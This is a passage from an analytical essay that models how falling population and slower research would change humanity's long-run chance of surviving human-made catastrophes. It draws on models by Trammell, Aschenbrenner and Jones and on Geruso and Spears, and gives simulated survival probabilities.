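A temporary population boom has the opposite effect. In a second run, the population grows by 2% for 40 years and then not at all for another 40, which returns it to its original path. As with a temporary burst of research, the hazard rises without any lasting gain, and the chance of survival falls by about 0.17 percentage points. A temporary bust, in which growth slows and then catches up, raises the chance of survival.

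By the same logic, the danger from fewer births today comes from the population staying below its earlier path. If the births were only postponed, so that people had fewer children now and their descendants had correspondingly more, then in the model, the dip would be slightly beneficial.

Aschenbrenner says such a lasting slowdown would "dramatically" lower the chance of survival but gives no figure, and the abstract of his 2020 version contains a similar warning. The simulations suggest a smaller drop. If 30 years without population growth did as much harm as the 30-year boom did good, the chance of survival would fall from 19.3% to about 18%. The size of the boom's benefit is also uncertain, since Aschenbrenner calls his method of matching the two paths imperfect.

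### How fast technology has to grow

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model does not include population, but it shows how much growth survival requires. Once the model's planner is making sacrifices, the hazard eventually falls by about 0.2% for each 1% rise in technology, at the values in their simulation. That is fast enough for survival if technology grows exponentially.

Suppose instead that technology grows only as a power of time, t^k. The hazard then falls in proportion to t^(−0.2k), and its sum over all future time is finite only if 0.2k is greater than 1. For other values of the parameters, the condition is

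k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1)).

The paper has α − β in the denominator, which would make the limit negative, but its other equations imply β − α. With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, k must be greater than 5, so technology would have to become more than 32 times as advanced each time the elapsed time doubled.

A constant number of researchers falls far short of that. With b = 3, technology grows in proportion to the cube root of time, so k is only a third. The hazard still falls, but eventually by only about 4.5% each time the elapsed time doubles, and catastrophe is certain in the end. Even with the more favourable values β = 4 and γ = 3, k would have to be greater than 1 to avoid this.

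On this test, a stable population and a shrinking one both end with a survival probability of zero, unless machines or other changes keep increasing the effective number of researchers.

The test is also too crude to compare realistic futures. If the effective number of researchers grew by 0.1% a year, technology would eventually grow exponentially and survival would be possible in principle. But the hazard would take about 10,000 years to halve, so the chance of survival would be far below one in a million. The chance of surviving a few centuries is a more useful measure.

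### Population decline and the planner

One can estimate that chance by putting Jones's equation for technological progress into Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which otherwise gives civilization a 65% chance of long-run survival. The result is an illustration rather than a forecast. Technology initially grows at 2% a year, b is 3, and the number of researchers begins to change today. A decline of 0.7% a year corresponds to a world fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman, and a decline of 1.7% to 1.2. The planner cares about average welfare, and the hazard does not depend directly on the number of people.

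| Number of researchers from today | Ceiling on technology, as a multiple of today's level | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 500 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows fast enough to keep technology growing at 2% | None | 86% | 69% | 66% |
| Constant | None | 85% | 44% | 20% |
| Shrinks by 0.7% a year | 2.1 | 85% | 42% | 17% |
| Shrinks by 1.7% a year | 1.65 | 86% | 43% | 18% |
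| Technology stops today | 1 | 90% | 58% | 34% |

Here, losing exponential growth lowers the chance of surviving 500 years from 69% to between 42% and 44%. Almost all of that drop also occurs with a constant population, so a shrinking population adds only a percentage point or two. Keeping technology growing at 2% a year would require the number of researchers to grow by 6% a year, which no plausible recovery in births could sustain.

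Freezing technology today (the last row) is safer for many thousands of years than advancing slowly, because today's hazard is 0.11% a year and the slow paths raise it to 0.16–0.18%. With a constant population, the hazard would take more than 50,000 years to fall back to today's level. In this illustration, the most dangerous course is to advance until the hazard peaks and then slow down.

The result also depends on the starting growth rate. If technology were growing by 1% a year today instead of 2%, the 1.7% decline would cap technology at a lower, less dangerous level. The chance of surviving 500 years would then be about 48%.

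### Why the turning point moves

With steady 2% growth, the hazard starts to fall when technology reaches 1.65 times today's level, because the planner then begins to spend on safety. The ceiling on technology under a 1.7% decline happens to be almost exactly the same, so it might seem that a shrinking civilization would narrowly miss the turning point.

In fact it would fall further short, because slower growth raises the turning point. At the turning point, the future is worth about 73 in the model's units if technology keeps growing by 2%, but only about 68 if it stops, so the planner waits longer before making sacrifices. If growth stops, the turning point is about 1.73 times today's level, which a population shrinking by 1.7% a year would never reach. It would never make sacrifices for safety, and the hazard would settle at about 0.18% a year.

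With the slower decline, technology passes the turning point after about 90 years. The planner then begins to give up consumption for safety, but never more than about 12% of potential consumption, because people stop getting richer. The hazard settles at practically the same level, 0.18% a year. Passing the turning point therefore does little good by itself, because safety comes from the long period of growth that follows. During that period in the original simulation, the planner gives up more than nine-tenths of potential consumption.

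### Fewer people might create less danger

The illustration assumes that the hazard at a given level of technology doesn't depend on how many people remain, which becomes hard to believe in the fastest decline. If the whole population shrank by 1.7% a year from today's roughly 8 billion, about 1.4 million people would be left after 500 years and about 240 after 1,000. The 1.4 million would be unlikely to maintain today's arsenals and laboratories, and by year 1,000 humanity would be close to dying out without any catastrophe.

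Climate change depends on total emissions, and the chance that a dangerous pathogen escapes depends on the total amount of hazardous research. Aschenbrenner's model lets risk depend on totals like these. If the population halves while each person's consumption and safety spending stay the same, lower total consumption cuts the hazard by 24% and lower total safety spending raises it by 23%. Because these changes multiply, the hazard falls by about 7%.

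Adding this modest scale effect to the 1.7% decline raises the chance of surviving 500 years from 43% to about 57%. If the hazard were fully proportional to population, the chance of never suffering a human-made catastrophe would rise to about 92%, but only because the population itself would disappear.

Some dangers hardly depend on population. A small country can maintain nuclear weapons, and a single laboratory may be enough to cause a disaster. A reduction in births would also come too late for dangers that grow quickly. Geruso and Spears make this point about climate change. When they wrote, the American government aimed to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, which was 27 years away. Fewer births could barely change the population by then, because the parents of the next few decades had already been born.

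Slower invention could reduce the danger more than a smaller population would. Suppose half of today's hazard came from developing new technology, with each step of progress carrying the same risk, and half came from existing technology. As research dwindled, the hazard from new technology would almost disappear. The 1.7% decline would then give civilization a 64% chance of surviving 500 years, not far below the 69% with steady growth. The difference would grow over longer periods because the danger from existing technology would remain.

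The case against slow growth can also fail if γ is below 1. With γ = 0.5, civilization would last about 200 years on average if growth continued. If growth stopped at the ceiling for the 1.7% decline, the annual hazard would be 0.18%, and civilization would last about 560 years on average.

### Protection that costs the same for everyone

A smaller population also has fewer people to pay for protection. This matters most when the cost does not depend on how many people need protecting. Deflecting an asteroid takes the same rockets whether it threatens ten billion people or ten million.

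Geruso and Spears compare two such populations with the same income per person. A 0.1% tax in the larger one would raise the equivalent of ten million people's entire incomes, while even a 50% tax in the smaller one would raise only half as much. If the project cost more than the smaller society's 50% tax could raise, that society could not survive by any ordinary means, while the larger one might hardly notice the expense.

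The same applies to some human-made dangers. Greenhouse gases remain in the atmosphere after the world stops adding to them, and removing a given amount would take a larger share of a smaller economy. A vaccine has to be invented before anyone can use it, and a network for detecting new diseases needs much of its equipment and expertise even if it protects few people. A larger economy would have the resources to deal with such problems, but people might choose not to use them, as Geruso and Spears acknowledge for climate change.

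The burden of fixed costs grows slowly when the population declines moderately. If incomes per person stayed the same, halving the population would double the share of income needed for a fixed project, so a programme that costs 0.01% of world output today would cost 0.02%. Falling from ten billion people to ten million would take about ten halvings, or about 1,000 years at a decline of 0.7% a year and about 400 years at 1.7%. Fixed costs are therefore only a weak reason to fear depopulation in the next century, but they become a strong reason if it continues for many centuries.

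Geruso and Spears leave out threats that become more or less likely as the population changes, so their example shows only part of the effect on total risk. They also worry that a disaster could wipe out a small population when a large one would survive. If a pandemic killed 99.9% of people, ten million would survive out of ten billion, but only 10,000 would survive out of ten million. The smaller group would have much less chance of rebuilding, so an event from which a large population could recover might be an existential catastrophe for a small one.

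### Whether the danger will still be there

Population decline may come too late to affect the main danger. A child born in 2026 is unlikely to be doing research before about 2050, so this year's birth rate can hardly change the number of researchers over the next 25 years. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard peaks near the end of that period if growth continues at 2%.

The effect on research could begin well before the population shrinks. Annual births peaked in 2014, according to Geruso and Spears, and those children will be 25 in 2039. After that, the number of potential young researchers will fall each year unless better education makes up for the decline in births. Total population will peak decades later, though Geruso and Spears cite projections that put the peak earlier than the UN does, in the 2070s (the research institute IIASA) or the 2060s (the University of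 Washington).

It is also unclear whether the hazard will peak so soon. In Aschenbrenner's earlier simulation, it rises for centuries, so the population would start to shrink long before the hazard peaked. Neither date is based on measurement.

The danger would continue even if the hazard peaked early. Suppose technology grows by 2% a year for another 60 years, and the number of researchers then falls by 1.7% a year. The hazard peaks on schedule, but growth slows while most of the cumulative risk is still to come. Technology approaches a ceiling of about 5.5 times today's level, and the hazard settles at about 0.14% a year. The chance of surviving 500 years is about 49%, compared with 43% if the decline starts now.

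That example is optimistic because it requires the number of researchers to grow about 37-fold in 60 years. If the number stayed constant until the decline began, the chance would be about 41%, slightly worse than if the decline began today. A delay helps only if the extra years bring enough growth to make civilization much safer. Otherwise, civilization reaches a more dangerous level before progress fades.

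The timing objection is much stronger if the danger ends within a few decades. Many people expect the outcome of advanced AI to be decided long before the world population has shrunk much. In the illustration, the chance of surviving the first century is 85% or 86% whether the number of researchers grows, stays constant or shrinks, so the demographic slowdown would make almost no difference if the danger were over by then.

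A demographic slowdown would make a large difference if safety depended on reaching a particular level of technology. Suppose the hazard follows the same paths as in the illustration but disappears once technology has doubled, perhaps because people have invented reliable defences. With 2% growth, technology doubles in 35 years, and civilization has a 95% chance of surviving until then. With a constant number of researchers, doubling takes about 117 years, and the chance is 83%. If the number of researchers shrinks by 0.7% a year, it takes about 240 years, and the chance falls to 66%. If the number shrinks by 1.7% a year, technology never doubles.
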